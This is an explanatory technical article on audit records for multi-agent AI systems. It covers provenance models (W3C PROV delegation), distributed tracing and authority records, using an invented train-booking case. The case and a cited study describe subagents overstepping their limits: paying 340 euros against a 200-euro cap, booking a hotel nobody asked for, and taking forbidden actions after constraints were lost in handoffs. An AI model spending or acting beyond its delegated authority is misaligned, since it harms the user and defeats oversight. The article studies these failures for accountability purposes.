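# Provenance data models and tracing conventions for multi-agent AI systems

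## What must a record of agents' actions answer?

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, picks the next step toward a goal, such as a web search, a file change or a payment, and other software carries it out. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on the same task. Operators record what the agents do so that they can find faults and determine who is responsible for unwanted results.

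Most formats for recording agents' actions come from two older fields, distributed tracing and provenance modelling. Engineers developed distributed tracing to follow a single request through the many programs that make up a large web service. Provenance modelling describes how a document or dataset came about, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard model for it, PROV. Developers now apply both to agents. These records can show that an action took place, but it is much less clear that either kind shows who gave the agent its task and what the agent had permission to do.

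### How agents divide a task

Definitions of "agent" differ in emphasis. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft proposed by two individuals and not endorsed by the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines an agent by its mechanism, as a running program whose behaviour depends wholly or partly on a non-deterministic decision process. The mechanism matters more for record-keeping because, as *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out, an agent may call different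 tools in a different order each time it receives the same request. Nobody can therefore work out from the program's code what it did on a particular occasion, and that information is lost unless it was recorded.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and gives parts of it to other agents, called subagents. Kühlewind and Birkholz stress that "subagent" describes a position rather than a kind of program, since the same software is an agent when a person calls it and a subagent when another agent does. A tool is anything an agent calls to read or change something outside the model, such as a database, a browser or a payment service.

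An orchestrator hands over work by writing a message. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, gives its models two rules: subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them, and the message to each subagent must be self-contained. Under rules like these, permissions pass down automatically, but an instruction reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator writes it into the message.

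### A train to Lyon

Suppose Mara asks an orchestrator to book a train to Lyon for at most 200 euros. The orchestrator gives the search to one subagent and the purchase to another, but includes the limit only in its message to the first. The purchase subagent tries to pay, the payment fails, and the job goes into a queue. An hour later the queue runs the job again under a new trace identifier, as though it were a new request, and the subagent buys a ticket for 340 euros.

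The case is invented, but Kühlewind and Birkholz use a similar one to motivate their proposal. A user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user would have to know which of the three agents was at fault, which ordinary records can't show.

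The experiments in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) suggest that an orchestrator could realistically drop the limit. They tested what happens to a constraint on a workflow, such as a missing approval, when one agent passes the work to another. When the receiving agent got the original state directly, every constraint survived and no agent took a forbidden action. When the constraint was repeatedly compressed over several handoffs, it vanished or softened enough to lose its force in 97.2 percent of cases, and a forbidden action followed in 31.9 percent. Another kind of rewriting, which the paper calls ownership deferral, disabled fewer constraints (76.7 percent) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8 percent). The permissions at the source stayed the same throughout.

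A spending cap isn't quite the same as a missing approval, so these rates don't carry over directly to Mara's case. Still, constraints disappeared much more often than agents broke them, so many runs lost a constraint without a visible violation, and checking only the results would miss those runs. If the purchase subagent had picked a 180-euro fare, the orchestrator would have made the same mistake, but Mara would never have noticed.

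### Principals, delegation and authorization

A principal is a person, organization or program whose authority a system can represent and limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the principals of an agent system in layers, from the human user through the company that operates the system, the orchestrator and the subagents down to the tools. Mara, the orchestrator and the purchase subagent are all principals.

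In a delegation, a principal assigns a task, and some authority to do it, to an agent that acts on the principal's behalf. Mishra and Sharad add that a delegation is durable, meaning that its scope persists independently of any single run of the software. The Lyon case depends on this durability, because Mara's request remained in effect after the first payment failed, and the retry an hour later was made under it.

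Delegations connect into a chain, which *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines as an ordered sequence $\langle p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n \rangle$, where $p_0$ is the human and each later principal received its authority from the one before. The paper then proposes a rule for how much authority each of them holds:

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

Here $S$ is a scope, the set of things a principal may do, and $\sqcap$ is the overlap of two scopes. Mara's scope for this task is one train to Lyon at up to 200 euros, and the orchestrator receives no more than that. The purchase subagent's role might allow it to pay for any ticket, but the overlap of that role with the orchestrator's scope is still one train to Lyon at up to 200 euros. Under this rule, the 340-euro payment exceeds the subagent's authority even though the message never mentioned a limit. *Bounded Agents* has the surrounding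 infrastructure compute the overlap so that it does not depend on what an agent writes, but no component computed it in Mara's case.

Authorization is permission for a particular action, including its scope and limits. People often confuse it with authentication, which only establishes who is calling. The payment service authenticated the purchase subagent, but that doesn't establish whether Mara had agreed to a 340-euro ticket. Surapani and colleagues point out more generally that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

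### What an investigator asks

Several of these papers draw up lists of what a reviewer should be able to find out afterwards. The one in *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, covers who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it used, under whose authority and against which constraints. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) asks for the state of the first principal's permissions when the work began, and for a way to check each access against the permissions in force at that moment. Mishra and Sharad want to know which actions belonged to the same delegation. The lists overlap a good deal, and five questions cover most of them:

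1. What happened?
2. In what order?
3. What led to it?
4. Who delegated it?
5. Was it within the permission that somebody had given?

The kind of record determines how many of these questions an investigator can answer. The simplest kind is a log, a series of timestamped messages from the programs involved. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the open-source project that maintains common standards for such data, says that log messages need not belong to any particular request and usually lack context such as where a call came from.

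A trace records one request's path through all the programs that handle it, as a tree of timed operations called spans. It supplies the missing context, but only within that request. Log messages can also include a trace's identifier, which lets OpenTelemetry users match them to the trace. Mara's booking, however, is split across two traces. The first contains the search and the failed payment, and the second contains the purchase. Unless someone has recorded a link between them, the trace with the 340-euro payment begins at the queue and doesn't lead back to the earlier events.

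A provenance graph connects a result to the activities that produced it, the inputs they used and the people or programs responsible. An investigator could trace the ticket back through the payment and the list of fares to Mara's request, if some program recorded each connection. PROV also has a relation for one party acting on behalf of another.

### What a plain log of the booking contains

Here is what a log of the Lyon case might look like, without trace identifiers:

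```
09:02:11  orchestrator    request received, user=mara
09:02:15  orchestrator    started search-agent
09:02:41  search-agent    timetable query ok, 6 fares
09:02:58  orchestrator    started purchase-agent
09:03:20  purchase-agent  payment failed: timeout
09:03:20  purchase-agent  job added to retry queue
10:03:22  purchase-agent  payment ok, 340.00 EUR
10:03:24  purchase-agent  ticket issued, Lyon
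```

| Question | What an investigator can get from this log |
|---|---|
| What happened? | One payment failed. Another, for 340 euros, succeeded, and a ticket to Lyon followed. |
| In what order? | The order of the timestamps, as far as the machines' clocks agree. |
| What led to it? | A guess. The queued job and the later payment share no identifier. |
| Who delegated it? | The orchestrator started the purchase subagent at 09:02. No entry ties the 10:03 payment to that start, or to Mara. |
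| Was it within someone's permission? | No answer. The 200-euro limit appears nowhere. |

The guess about the retry is easy with eight lines and one customer. On a busy system, the same subagent might make hundreds of payments between 09:03 and 10:03, some for other people going to Lyon, and matching by time would no longer work.

Even careful logging can leave the last two questions open. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a widely used catalogue of security requirements, covers the content of audit records in control AU-3. As worded in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, the control requires a record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. A log of the 340-euro payment could meet all six requirements, and even name Mara as an associated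 individual, without recording delegation or its limits, because neither is on the list.

Adding Mara's name to the payment entry would not show whether she approved the fare herself or a subagent chose it without asking her. The entry would read "user=mara, payment ok" in both cases. *SARC* states that an agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user, and that the record has to distinguish between them.

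### Execution records and authority records

Answering the first three questions requires an execution record of what a component did, when, and after which call. The other two require an authority record of who permitted an action, for whom, within what limits and until when. Logs and traces are mostly execution records, while a provenance graph can hold some of both.

Delegations and causal chains need separate treatment because their boundaries differ. Mishra and Sharad observe that one delegation can authorize causally unconnected actions, and that one causal chain can pass through several delegations. Mara's booking is an example of the first pattern, since one delegation covers two traces. Mishra and Sharad also offer a proof that nobody can, in general, recover delegations from execution data that does not already include them. If the proof is right, someone has to write the authority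 record at the time.

In the Lyon case, the record would need at least two entries. One would show that Mara allowed the orchestrator to buy a train ticket to Lyon for up to 200 euros. The other would show that the orchestrator passed the purchase to a subagent without a limit. Together, they would show that the mistake happened at the second handoff, which details of the payment alone could not show.

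Such a record also has to show whether an action was authorized when it happened. Suppose Mara had cancelled her request at 9:30. The execution record of the 10:03 payment would be identical, but the payment would be unauthorized, whatever the price. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat authorization as a state that changes during a run, and propose separate records for actions, delegations and each change in what an agent may do.

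If the payment service had received the 200-euro limit, it would have refused this charge, and there would be nothing to investigate. Such enforcement is probably worth building first. But it requires some component to pass the limit to the service, which is most of the work of keeping an authority record. Surapani and colleagues add that a system that blocks actions without being able to explain them cannot distinguish correct refusals from incorrect ones.

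They use the term "attribution gap" for calls that have valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorized. They consider such calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate. Their only figure for how common the problem is comes from a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata, in which 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. An industry survey is weak evidence for the exact share. Booth and colleagues ask industry how an organization can bind an agent's actions to a human authorization, which they treat as an open question. The NIST centre that runs the project has published a summary of the replies and still invites comments on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's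 abbreviation for "super intelligence").

An organization that keeps authority records still has to decide what a missing record means. Mishra and Sharad note that simply attaching a delegation identifier to each event doesn't distinguish "not delegated" from "telemetry missing". If an investigator finds no delegation for the 340-euro payment, a subagent may have acted on its own, or a queue may have dropped the identifier when it reran the job.

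## How does the W3C PROV model represent who acted for whom?

PROV has a standard relation for one party acting on behalf of another, which makes it a natural place to look for an authority record. W3C published the model in several documents. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the types and relations, and *PROV-O* (2013) expresses them as an ontology for linked data on the web. PROV-N is a notation for human readers. *PROV-CONSTRAINTS* specifies what a program may infer from a record and what makes a record invalid. PROV builds on the earlier Open Provenance Model, as Surapani and colleagues note.

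PROV is about a decade older than agents built on language models, but developers can reuse much of it. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), an extension for workflows that AI agents steer, builds on PROV's Agent type, one of the model's three core types.

### Three types and seven relations

An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a train ticket. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as a payment. An agent is something that bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does. This definition is wider than the usual meaning of "AI agent", so Mara, the orchestrator, the purchase subagent and the railway company are all agents in PROV. PROV has agent subtypes for people, organizations and running software.

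Seven core relations connect the three types.

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the Lyon booking |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | An activity began to use an entity. | The payment used the list of fares. |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity finished producing an entity. | The payment produced the ticket. |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity came out of another by transformation, update or construction. | The orchestrator's message to the purchase subagent came out of Mara's request. |
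| `wasInformedBy` | One activity used some unspecified entity that another had produced. | The retry used something that the failed payment left behind. |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity and some responsibility for it. | The purchase subagent had a role in the payment. |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity's existence. | Mara is responsible for the request. |
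| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility. | The purchase subagent acted for the orchestrator. |

The relation names are in the past tense because W3C wanted verbs that express what happened, not what may or will happen. Permissions concern what may happen, so they fit this vocabulary awkwardly.

Derivation takes more judgement than the other relations. If a painter mixes a colour and never applies it, the activity of painting used that colour and generated a picture, but most people wouldn't say the picture derives from the unused paint. W3C leaves whoever writes the record to decide when a derivation holds.

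Plans and bundles also matter for delegation. A plan is an entity representing steps that one or more agents intended to take toward a goal, and an association can name the plan an agent relied on. W3C does not prescribe a plan's contents or format. A bundle is a named set of PROV statements that is itself an entity, so a record can state who wrote the bundle and when. W3C calls this "provenance of provenance".

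### The booking as a graph

Here is the Lyon case in PROV-N. The listing omits the declarations of entities, activities and agents, because a program can infer each one's type from its position in a relation. It also omits the messages to the search subagent.

```
wasAttributedTo(request, mara)
wasDerivedFrom(purchaseMessage, request)
wasGeneratedBy(fares, search, 2026-10-05T09:02:41)
used(payment1, fares)
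used(payment1, purchaseMessage)
wasGeneratedBy(retryJob, payment1, 2026-10-05T09:03:20)
used(payment2, retryJob)
wasGeneratedBy(ticket, payment2, 2026-10-05T10:03:24)
wasAssociatedWith(payment2, purchaseAgent)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchaseAgent, orchestrator, payment2)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, mara, payment2)
```

An investigator reads backwards from the ticket, which the second payment generated. That payment used the retry job that the first payment generated, so a program may infer `wasInformedBy(payment2, payment1)`. The plain log lacked this connection. The first payment used the list of fares and the orchestrator's message, and the message derives from Mara's request. A separate path runs through the agents, from the purchase subagent to the orchestrator to Mara.

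This works only if the queue (or the code around it) keeps an identifier for the retry job and records that the second payment used it. Otherwise, the path from the ticket stops at 10:03, as the log did.

The 200-euro limit appears nowhere in the eleven statements. The recorder could store the text of the request and of the purchase message in PROV's `prov:value` attribute, and a person comparing them would notice that one lacks the limit. PROV cannot express the result of that comparison. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing for language-model agents, finds the same gap in its mapping to PROV. The standard does not include relations such as "supports" and "contradicts" because they depend on the content of what agents produced, while PROV records how they produced it.

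The last line of the listing is also questionable. It records that the orchestrator acted on Mara's behalf in a payment 140 euros above her limit, and it would be the same for a 180-euro ticket. Whether the line is true depends on what W3C meant by acting on someone's behalf.

### What the working group meant by delegation

The relation `actedOnBehalfOf(id; ag2, ag1, a, attrs)` means that the delegate `ag2` acted for the responsible agent `ag1`. The identifier for the link (`id`), the activity for which this holds (`a`) and the list of further attributes (`attrs`) are optional.

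The working group called delegation "responsibility" until May 2012. The members needed a new definition when they decided to rename it, and Luc Moreau proposed one in *Re: delegation definition* (2012). Delegation would be the assignment of authority to an agent to carry out a specific activity, while the agent it represents "remains responsible" for the outcome. Several members approved within a day.

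Timothy Lebo wanted to weaken the second half. In his version the represented agent only "retains some responsibility", which matches the loose sense of responsibility in PROV's other agent relations. Simon Miles preferred that version but found the word "authority" too domain-specific, since it brought in a particular social relationship. He understood the relation to mean that both agents have some responsibility for the activity, and that the delegate's actions carry out the other agent's responsibility as well as its own. He proposed "transfer of responsibility" instead.

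Moreau's compromise kept both words in the published definition of delegation, which is "the assignment of authority and responsibility" to a delegate. The agent that the delegate acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The definition doesn't specify how much authority the delegate receives or how the parties divide the responsibility. In W3C's example, a student acted for a supervisor, who acted for a department chair, who acted for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but W3C explicitly declines to say to what degree.

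The definition also allows an agent to be given the assignment "by itself or by another agent". When Miles asked what this meant, Moreau explained that Lebo wanted the relation to cover an agent that volunteers to represent another. The final text of PROV-DM therefore includes "altruistic initiative by the representative agent" alongside contracts.

Suppose the purchase subagent had booked a hotel in Lyon because it guessed that Mara would need one. PROV would still let a record state that the subagent acted on her behalf, although nobody had asked it to. The same relation therefore covers agents that had permission and agents that only meant to help, and an investigator can't tell them apart by the relation's name.

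The companion documents are closer to Miles's reading. PROV-O introduces delegation as a case where agents are responsible for other agents' actions, without mentioning authority. PROV-CONSTRAINTS describes a supervising agent delegating some responsibility for part of an activity to a subordinate agent.

The new name also made the direction of the relation easy to misread. Soiland-Reyes, in *Eg-37-delegation-direction*, gives the example of Alice, who lets her secretary Bob read her email. The basic statement, that Bob acted on behalf of Alice, is clear. But in the longer form that PROV-O uses to attach details, the link runs from Bob through a node called "Delegation" to Alice, and a reader can easily conclude that Bob delegated to Alice. The name of the property that points to Alice adds to the confusion. Zednik (2012), comparing the formats, notes that PROV-O calls it simply `prov:agent`,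 while the data model uses the term responsible agent. A developer who gets the direction wrong would record that Mara acted on behalf of her orchestrator.

### What a program may infer from the relation

PROV-CONSTRAINTS puts the meaning of each relation into formal rules, and where a rule and its explanation in prose seem to differ, the rule takes priority. The main rule for delegation is Inference 14:

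$$\text{actedOnBehalfOf}(ag_1, ag_2, a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wasAssociatedWith}(a, ag_1) \,\wedge\, \text{wasAssociatedWith}(a, ag_2)$$

Under PROV's rule for delegation, if one agent acted for another in an activity, both were associated with that activity. Lebo had asked in a December 2012 mailing-list thread whether naming an activity in the relation implied this for the delegate, and under the rule it does. The two associations may refer to different plans or to none.

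For the Lyon booking, the rule makes the line about the purchase subagent's association redundant. It also implies `wasAssociatedWith(payment2, mara)`, so a program that applies the rule will add a statement that Mara had a role in the 340-euro payment and some responsibility for it. She may dispute this when she asks for her money back. But if the recorder leaves out the link to Mara to avoid that statement, the record no longer shows that the payment began with her request.

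Under another rule, when a link doesn't name an activity, a program must assume the link refers to some unknown activity in which both agents had a role. `actedOnBehalfOf` therefore can't describe a permission that nobody has used yet. If Mara allows a purchase and the orchestrator never starts it, there is no purchase for the link to refer to. The recorder could name the conversation in which she gave permission as the activity, but then the link would cover only the conversation, not the purchase.

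The remaining rules for delegation are weak. One derives a general influence relation from each delegation, others check identifiers and types, and the last requires the responsible agent to have come into existence before the delegate ceased to exist. The responsible agent could therefore have ceased to exist long before the delegate did anything. The rules also allow loops, so a record in which two agents each acted for the other in the same payment is valid.

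The rules also don't make the relation transitive, so a program may not infer "A acted for C" from "A acted for B" and "B acted for C". The constraints don't discuss transitivity for `actedOnBehalfOf`, but the omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because W3C dealt with transitivity relation by relation. The constraints make `alternateOf` and `specializationOf`, which link descriptions of the same thing, transitive. `wasInformedBy` is not transitive, and the constraints include a counterexample to show why. They also state that no transitivity inference exists for `wasDerivedFrom`, and Moreau (2013) told the group that its members had reached no consensus on the point.

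### Is the relation the same as a delegation chain?

Surapani and colleagues claim that `actedOnBehalfOf` "corresponds exactly to the delegation chain". They treat the whole chain as the transitive closure of the individual links, meaning every connection reachable by following successive links. If they are right, recording provenance and reconstructing the chain of principals would be the same operation.

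An investigator can follow the links from the purchase subagent to the orchestrator to Mara and get the right names in the right order. Any program can walk through a graph this way, even without a transitivity rule. But without that rule, the result is the investigator's own conclusion, and PROV does not guarantee it.

Even the names can come out wrong, though. Suppose the orchestrator also serves a second customer, Idris, and the recorder omits the activities:

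```
actedOnBehalfOf(purchaseAgent, orchestrator)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, mara)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, idris)
```

The closure now connects the purchase subagent to both customers, and the record doesn't show whose ticket it bought. PROV allows records like this. In the main example in W3C's PROV-O, an analyst called Derek acted on behalf of a newspaper, and the link between them doesn't name either of the two activities he took part in.

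Naming the activity in each link solves the problem if every link names the same one. W3C does this in PROV-DM for a programmer who acted for a researcher, who acted for a funder, all within a single workflow, and the Lyon listing copies the pattern. But a system that records its own steps would more naturally write that the orchestrator acted for Mara in handling the booking, and that the subagent acted for the orchestrator in making the payment. PROV-DM has no relation to show that one of these activities is part of the other, so the investigator would have to join the two links through the data, from the payment back to the request. That would mix the graph of who passed authority to whom with the graph of where information came from. Surapani and colleagues separate the two graphs earlier in their review and warn that conflating them obscures the analysis.

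The bigger difference is that each step of a chain in *Bounded Agents* passes on authority within a scope. PROV links have no scopes to compare, and a PROV chain can include a volunteer who received no authority from anyone. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, also includes authority in its definition of a delegation chain. It defines the chain as the steps from the original user through any intermediate agents, representing "the transitive flow of authority".

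Surapani and colleagues also set requirements of their own that the relation doesn't meet. They want a delegation to name the permitted operations, resources and recipients, the time window, the purpose and how many more times an agent may delegate. They also want the scope to narrow at each step and principals to be able to revoke the delegation. They rate provenance tokens, the family of mechanisms closest to PROV, as covering explicit delegation only partially and the narrowing of scope not at all. "Exactly" is therefore too strong. If the links are complete and carefully written, the relation gives the order of the principals in a chain, but information about the authority each one held has to come from another source.

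### Scope, limits, expiry and consent

The table sets out what an authority record for Mara's booking would need, what the relation offers, and what else in PROV comes closest.

| Needed in the record | Standard field in `actedOnBehalfOf` | Closest alternative in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: one train to Lyon | Only the optional activity | A plan |
| Limit: 200 euros | None | An added attribute, or a plan |
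| Expiry | None; the relation takes no time argument | A permission as an entity, with an end time |
| Revocation | None | An activity that invalidates the permission |
| Proof that Mara agreed | None | Attribution of the permission to Mara, without proof |

The simplest remedy is an added attribute:

```
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, mara, payment2, [ ex:maxPriceEUR=200 ])
```

This is valid PROV, and it remains valid even if another statement gives the price as 340 euros. W3C doesn't define what attributes outside PROV's own namespace mean, so a standard validator won't treat this one as a limit. Another company might call it `acme:budget`, and no program could match the two names without a further agreement that they mean the same thing. The attribute also belongs to a link that the recorder writes after each payment, whereas Mara gave her permission once, in advance.

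A plan has the advantage of being a standard argument of a PROV association. The longest worked example in PROV-DM records the publication of W3C's own drafts. It includes the publication policy, as a plan, and the requests that must precede each publication, so that auditors could check that staff followed the process. In the Lyon case, the orchestrator's association with the payment could refer to a plan that includes the 200-euro limit, and the purchase subagent's association could refer to a plan without it. Inference 14 allows the two plans to differ, and the record would then show where the limit was lost.

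But a plan describes what agents intended to do, which isn't always what they were allowed to do. For example, an agent can write itself a plan to buy a first-class ticket without permission. PROV also has no rule for checking an activity against its plan. W3C mentions this check as one use for plans but leaves it to applications.

A third option is to treat the permission as an entity in its own right:

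```
entity(permission, [ ex:destination="Lyon", ex:maxPriceEUR=200 ])
wasAttributedTo(permission, mara)
used(payment2, permission)
```

The permission now exists before anyone acts on it, and several payments can refer to it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) proposes something similar for an organization's policies. It uses `wasDerivedFrom` to link each specification of authority to the version it came from, so an auditor can go back through the versions and see who approved each change.

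Entities can also end. PROV's invalidation relation covers destruction, consumption and expiry, and W3C illustrates expiry with a bar's two-for-one offer that lapses after happy hour. If Mara had cancelled her request at 9:30, the recorder could write:

```
wasInvalidatedBy(permission, cancellation, 2026-10-05T09:30:00)
```

If the subagent still pays at 10:03, after its permission has lapsed, PROV has no way to express that order of events. Its rules require every use of an entity to come before the entity's invalidation, because an invalidated entity is no longer available for use. If other statements establish that the use came later, the whole record becomes invalid, as though it described something impossible, even though it describes the violation that the investigator is looking for. If only the clock times reveal the order, a validator accepts the record, because it ignores clock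 times when it checks the order of events. W3C allows applications to flag times that look inconsistent but does not require them to. *From Agent Traces to Trust* also lists invalidation among the relations that PROV expresses more weakly than agent records require.

The recorder could avoid the contradiction by omitting the statement that the payment used the permission. That might be more accurate, because the purchase subagent never saw Mara's limit. But then nothing would connect the payment to the permission, and the record would look the same as one where someone forgot to record the connection.

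Consent is the hardest item to add, since a PROV statement is only a claim by whoever wrote it. The orchestrator could falsely write that Mara gave permission for 400 euros, and the statement would still be valid PROV. Bundles help a little, because statements from Mara's own device could go into one bundle and the orchestrator's into another, each attributed to its source, for an investigator to compare. A standard validator won't compare them. It checks each bundle independently, so two bundles that give different limits for the same permission both pass. Attributing a bundle to Mara also doesn't prove that she wrote it. That requires a signature or something equivalent. PROV does not define one, but schemes such as *HDP* (2026) add one to the delegation record.

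## How does distributed tracing follow one request through many agents?

A PROV record of the Lyon booking is only as accurate and complete as the statements somebody writes about who used what and who acted for whom. Distributed tracing requires much less from developers. Each program passes a few identifiers along with every call it makes, and other software later uses them to rebuild the path of the request.

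### The problem that X-Trace and Dapper solved

*X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) uses Wikipedia as an example. In June 2006 the site ran on 33 web caches, 4 load balancers, 105 web servers and 14 database servers. Suppose a user edits a page, reloads it and sees the old version. One of the caches has probably returned a stale copy. To find out which one, the administrators would need to find the right logs and match their entries, but they have no common way to do either, even if every machine keeps a log. Repeating the request may not help, because it would probably take a different path.

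Google had the same problem on a larger scale. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) reported in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* that a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer might notice that searches were slow but be unable to guess which service was at fault.

Software has two ways to work out which records belong to the same request. It can infer this statistically from the messages machines exchange, which requires no changes to the programs but is less precise. Or every program can tag its records with an identifier that travels with the request, as in X-Trace and Dapper.

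Fonseca and colleagues tried X-Trace on a photo-sharing website and an experimental network, and found six faults they had introduced on purpose. They did not test whether administrators would find faults faster with it than with ordinary tools. Dapper has better evidence of usefulness, since it had run at Google for more than two years and about 200 engineers opened its interface on a typical weekday. Sigelman and colleagues reported that it helped more with performance problems than with finding faults. Neither team designed its system to establish who had permission for an operation.

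### From a request to a tree of spans

Two current specifications cover most of the mechanism. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* defines spans, and W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines how programs pass the identifiers to each other over HTTP, the protocol of the web. For the first part of Mara's booking, tracing works like this:

1. Mara's request reaches the orchestrator without any tracing identifiers, so the orchestrator's instrumentation creates a trace identifier.
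2. The instrumentation opens a span for the whole request, with its own identifier and a start time. This is the root span, which has no parent.
3. When the orchestrator calls the search subagent, the instrumentation adds the trace identifier and the root span's identifier to the call.
4. The search subagent's instrumentation reads both and opens a child span. The child keeps the trace identifier, gets a new span identifier and records the root span as its parent. When the subagent calls a tool, it passes on its own span identifier in the same way.
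5. Each program ends its spans when the work is finished and exports them to a central store, separately from its reply to the caller.
6. The store groups the spans by trace identifier and connects each one to its parent.

X-Trace already had the rule that makes the last step possible. Whenever a program passes a request on, the current operation becomes the parent of the next one, which gets a new identifier:

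$$\text{next.parentID} \leftarrow \text{current.opID}, \qquad \text{next.opID} \leftarrow \text{unique}()$$

Both teams also had reasons to export the tracing data separately from the replies. Fonseca and colleagues wanted the data to survive when a request failed, since that is when administrators need it most. At Google, a reply might be smaller than ten kilobytes while its trace contained thousands of spans, so including the trace would have made the reply much larger. Some programs also replied to their callers before all their own calls had finished, so the reply couldn't include complete data about those calls.

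An OpenTelemetry span has the fields below. The values describe the failed payment in Mara's booking, with shortened identifiers.

| Field | Value for the failed payment |
|---|---|
| Name | `payment` |
| Span context | Trace `7c1e`, span `e505`, plus flags and optional data for particular tracing systems |
| Parent | `d404`, the purchase subagent's span |
| Kind | Client, for an outgoing call |
| Start and end | 09:03:00 and 09:03:20 |
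| Attributes | `ex.destination=Lyon` |
| Events | `timeout` at 09:03:20 |
| Links | None |
| Status | Error |

Only the span context travels to the next program. The name, times and attributes stay behind until the program exports them. Over HTTP, the identifiers travel in a header called `traceparent`. When the orchestrator calls the purchase subagent, it sends this:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6688a1c0de5512f3ab-a1017be2c94d0f36-01

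version      00
trace-id     7c1e5a90b3d24f6688a1c0de5512f3ab   (16 bytes)
parent-id    a1017be2c94d0f36                   (8 bytes)
trace-flags  01
```

The `parent-id` identifies the orchestrator's current span, which becomes the parent of any span the receiver opens. The flag `01` means the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. A second header, `tracestate`, can hold up to 32 entries with data for particular tracing products.

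This version of the header is a W3C Recommendation, the final stage of W3C's process. Its successor, Level 2, was still a Candidate Recommendation in August 2025, according to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025). Level 2 mainly adds a flag for random trace identifiers. Sundaram explained in a request for a review of the draft that the flag guarantees at least seven random bytes in the identifier, which other systems can use to decide which traces to keep.

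Here is the tree that the store would build from the first part of the booking:

```
trace 7c1e

span  parent  operation                       start     duration
a101  none    orchestrator: handle request    09:02:11  69 s
b202  a101      search-agent: find trains     09:02:15  26 s
c303  b202        timetable query             09:02:20  21 s
d404  a101      purchase-agent: buy ticket    09:02:58  22 s
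e505  d404        payment (error: timeout)    09:03:00  20 s
f606  d404        add job to retry queue      09:03:20  under 1 s
```

Unlike the plain log, the tree shows which call each operation belongs to, even if the purchase subagent is working for hundreds of customers at once. It also makes the order of events more reliable. If the subagent's clock is five seconds slow, its span will seem to start before the orchestrator called it. Because a server can't receive a request before the client sends it, Dapper's analysis tools could put limits on how far off the server's timestamps were.

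### What happens to the queued retry

The retry an hour later appears as a 4-second span, `0a17`, with two child spans, one for the payment and one for issuing the ticket. How `0a17` relates to the earlier spans depends on how the queue handled the tracing identifiers.

```
                  trace   span   parent   link
context passed    7c1e    0a17   f606     none
link added        19d4    0a17   none     7c1e/f606
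neither           19d4    0a17   none     none
```

If the queue stores the span context with the job and the retry uses it as its parent, the purchase becomes part of the original trace. An investigator can then follow the trace from the 340-euro payment back through the retry, the queue and the purchase subagent to Mara's request. The trace covers more than 61 minutes, although its root span lasted only 69 seconds. OpenTelemetry allows this because a program may use a span's context after the span has ended. X-Trace handled stored messages similarly. Fonseca and colleagues noted that an email server could forward a message later without losing the causal connection, because the message contained the identifiers.

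A span link connects two spans without making one the parent of the other, and the spans may belong to different traces. With a link, the retry starts a new trace, `19d4`, whose first span links to `f606`. The developer can add attributes to the link, such as `ex.reason=retry`. The investigator can still get from the payment to Mara's request by following one link between traces.

Getting from the failed payment to the later purchase is harder, because `f606` ended an hour before the retry and OpenTelemetry doesn't allow programs to add links to a finished span. Someone who starts from the failed payment has to search the trace store for later spans that link back to it.

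If the queue drops the identifiers altogether, the retry's instrumentation receives a job without a `traceparent` value. Under W3C's processing model, it then creates a new trace identifier, as it would for a new customer. This happened in the original Lyon example. The resulting trace has a root span, a payment and a ticket, but no error or warning to indicate that anything came before.

If the store never receives the purchase subagent's span `d404`, the investigator can still see that a span is missing, because the failed payment lists `d404` as its parent. Lost context leaves no such clue. According to W3C's charter, broken traces are a frequent problem and occur when a program along the way loses the context or restarts the trace.

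### Why queues and company boundaries break traces

Both ways of connecting the retry require the queue to keep two identifiers for an hour. Keeping identifiers with deferred work was fairly easy at Google, because almost all programs used the same few libraries for threads, deferred work and remote calls. Sigelman and colleagues changed those libraries once, so that every deferred task stored the trace context of the code that created it. Even so, 40 C++ and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed some manual work to pass the context on. An agent system whose agents, queue and payment service come from different suppliers has no shared libraries to change, so it will probably need more manual work.

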